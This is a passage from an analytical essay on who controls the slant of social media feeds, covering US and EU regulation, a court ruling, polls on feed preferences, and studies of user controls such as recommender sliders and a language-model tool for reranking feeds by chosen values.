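A rule against slant can shift the power to slant information from a company to a government. The US official who called Brazil's rule on candidates' posts censorship had this worry, and it applies equally to the American order. That order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and another president could keep the wording but change the example. This has happened in China, where rules for chatbots require companies to limit political content.

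In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts, the US Supreme Court's majority treated choosing and arranging posts as a form of expression. It said a government may not override those choices merely to get a balance of views it prefers. It did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior. American law may therefore protect a deliberate slant more firmly than an accidental one.

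Defenders of regulation can reply that officials can enforce many rules without judging any message. A regulator can check whether X gives researchers data, or whether it offers a feed without profiling, without taking a view on immigration. The fine on X was for failures of this kind. This is a better defence than arguing that someone selects what people see anyway, and that voters can remove a government but not the owner of X. Voters in democracies do have that power, but it offers little reassurance to the side that lost the last election.

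The reply covers less of the DSA than its supporters might like. The Commission had to decide that lawful videos about sadness or body image are harmful in quantity before it could find a rabbit hole on TikTok. There is a good case for that decision when the viewer is 14. But if the same method were applied to "civic discourse", another of the DSA's risks, officials would be deciding how much of a political view is too much. The US order also requires a judgment about neutrality, which depends on the baseline, as it did for the pages about the tram line. Its defenders can say that any buyer may decide what to buy, which is fair as long as agencies don't use contracts to influence the versions offered to the public.

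### Whether people want control, and use it

Letting users choose how their feeds are filtered avoids the problem of who should judge, provided they want to choose. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest social media users, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones.

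Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which discussed YouGov's figures at the end of August, reports that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age. It suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. It is just as plausible that people become heavy users because they already enjoy an algorithmic feed.

People's behavior looks different from what they tell pollsters. At the start of Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 76% of participants were using X's algorithmic feed, although X offers a chronological one. The participants were regular users of a single platform, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the default surely explains part of the gap. An app's design can also make it hard for users to keep the feed they choose. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep their choice of a feed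 without profiling, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept switching people back.

### An experiment with sliders

A chronological feed is a crude control because it only turns the ranking off. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026) tested a finer one in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* They are not the team that tested YouTube recommendations. Their paper was reposted in July 2026 but dates from a 2024 conference, and they recruited their participants in late 2021.

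The researchers built a news recommender with 40,000 articles on 11 political topics, such as abortion and taxes. Each of 102 Americans rated 30 articles up or down, which took about an hour. Half of them also had a page of sliders. It displayed the political lean and the mix of topics in their top 200 recommendations, and they could drag any slider to change these. The system then ranked articles by

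score = 0.4 × predicted chance of an up-vote + 0.6 × match with the user's settings

Liu and colleagues used ratings from the website AllSides, which placed each article between −2 (extreme liberal) and +2 (extreme conservative). A feed's extremeness is the average distance of its articles from zero. Its diversity depends on the share p of articles at each of the five ratings:

diversity = −Σ p × log(p) ÷ log(5)

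Extremeness and diversity can vary independently. Ten articles rated +1 have an extremeness of 1 and a diversity of 0. Five rated +1 and five rated −1 have the same extremeness but a diversity of 0.43.

The table gives the change in extremeness over the session, with participants divided by how extreme their recommendations were at the start.

| Recommendations at the start | With sliders | With votes only |
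|---|---|---|
| Least extreme third | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Middle third | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| Most extreme third | −0.40 | −0.01 |

People whose recommendations were moderately or extremely partisan at first used the sliders to make them milder, while those who started with mild ones made them somewhat more partisan. On average, people moved towards milder articles. The diversity of articles also fell, by about the same amount with sliders (0.17) as without (0.16).

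These results are tentative. Each cell of the table represents only about 17 people. The differences between the groups are significant by the usual test but not by the stricter one the researchers also applied because they tested four hypotheses on each measure. The experiment also can't show whether people would seek out such controls, because the software sent them to the slider page after every five articles.

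The clearest benefit was that participants became more aware of their feeds. Those without sliders mostly agreed that they had seen diverse views, but their agreement dropped substantially when the researchers showed them a chart of the articles' political leanings. A chart of someone's own feed may therefore be a more useful disclosure than a paragraph in the terms and conditions. People with sliders felt they had learned more about how recommenders work, but they enjoyed the articles less.

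### Reordering a feed by chosen values

Other tools let people adjust their feeds by values rather than political positions. Kolluri and colleagues built Alexandria, a browser extension that lets users reorder their X feed using 78 values. The researchers collected 145 values from six frameworks in psychology and social media research, dropped those that a single post cannot express, and merged those that tended to occur together. A language model rates each value as absent, weak or strong in a post. Users choose which values to move up or down, and the feed reorders immediately.

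The model agreed with human raters about whether a value was present in 81% of cases. On a scale from 0 to 2, its ratings were off by 0.45 on average, compared with 0.61 for an individual human rater. It is still a filtering system, though, and any slant in how it interprets a value such as caring for others affects the feed of everyone who selects that value.

Twelve people who tried Alexandria said in interviews that they liked the control and became more aware of the values in their feeds. In an experiment with 257 people, those with the full library could express what they wanted more precisely than those limited to a single framework. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' re-ranked feeds bore almost no resemblance to X's order, which also suggests that such tools can change feeds a great deal.

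Browser extensions that rerank a feed can counter a slant the platform's algorithm has learned, and even a boost from the operator, because they ignore the platform's scores. But they can only rearrange the posts the platform sends, so they can't restore one that X has held back. They also work only for people who install them.

More control does not reliably widen what people see. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted Twitter feeds by what users said they wanted, posts from the other political side mostly dropped out. A chronological feed can also narrow what people see, because the accounts they choose to follow separate the two parties more than Twitter's algorithm did. Alexandria can't easily help someone who wants a broader feed. Its designers had to leave out "Diversity of Content" because the model scores one post at a time, and diversity is a property of the whole feed.
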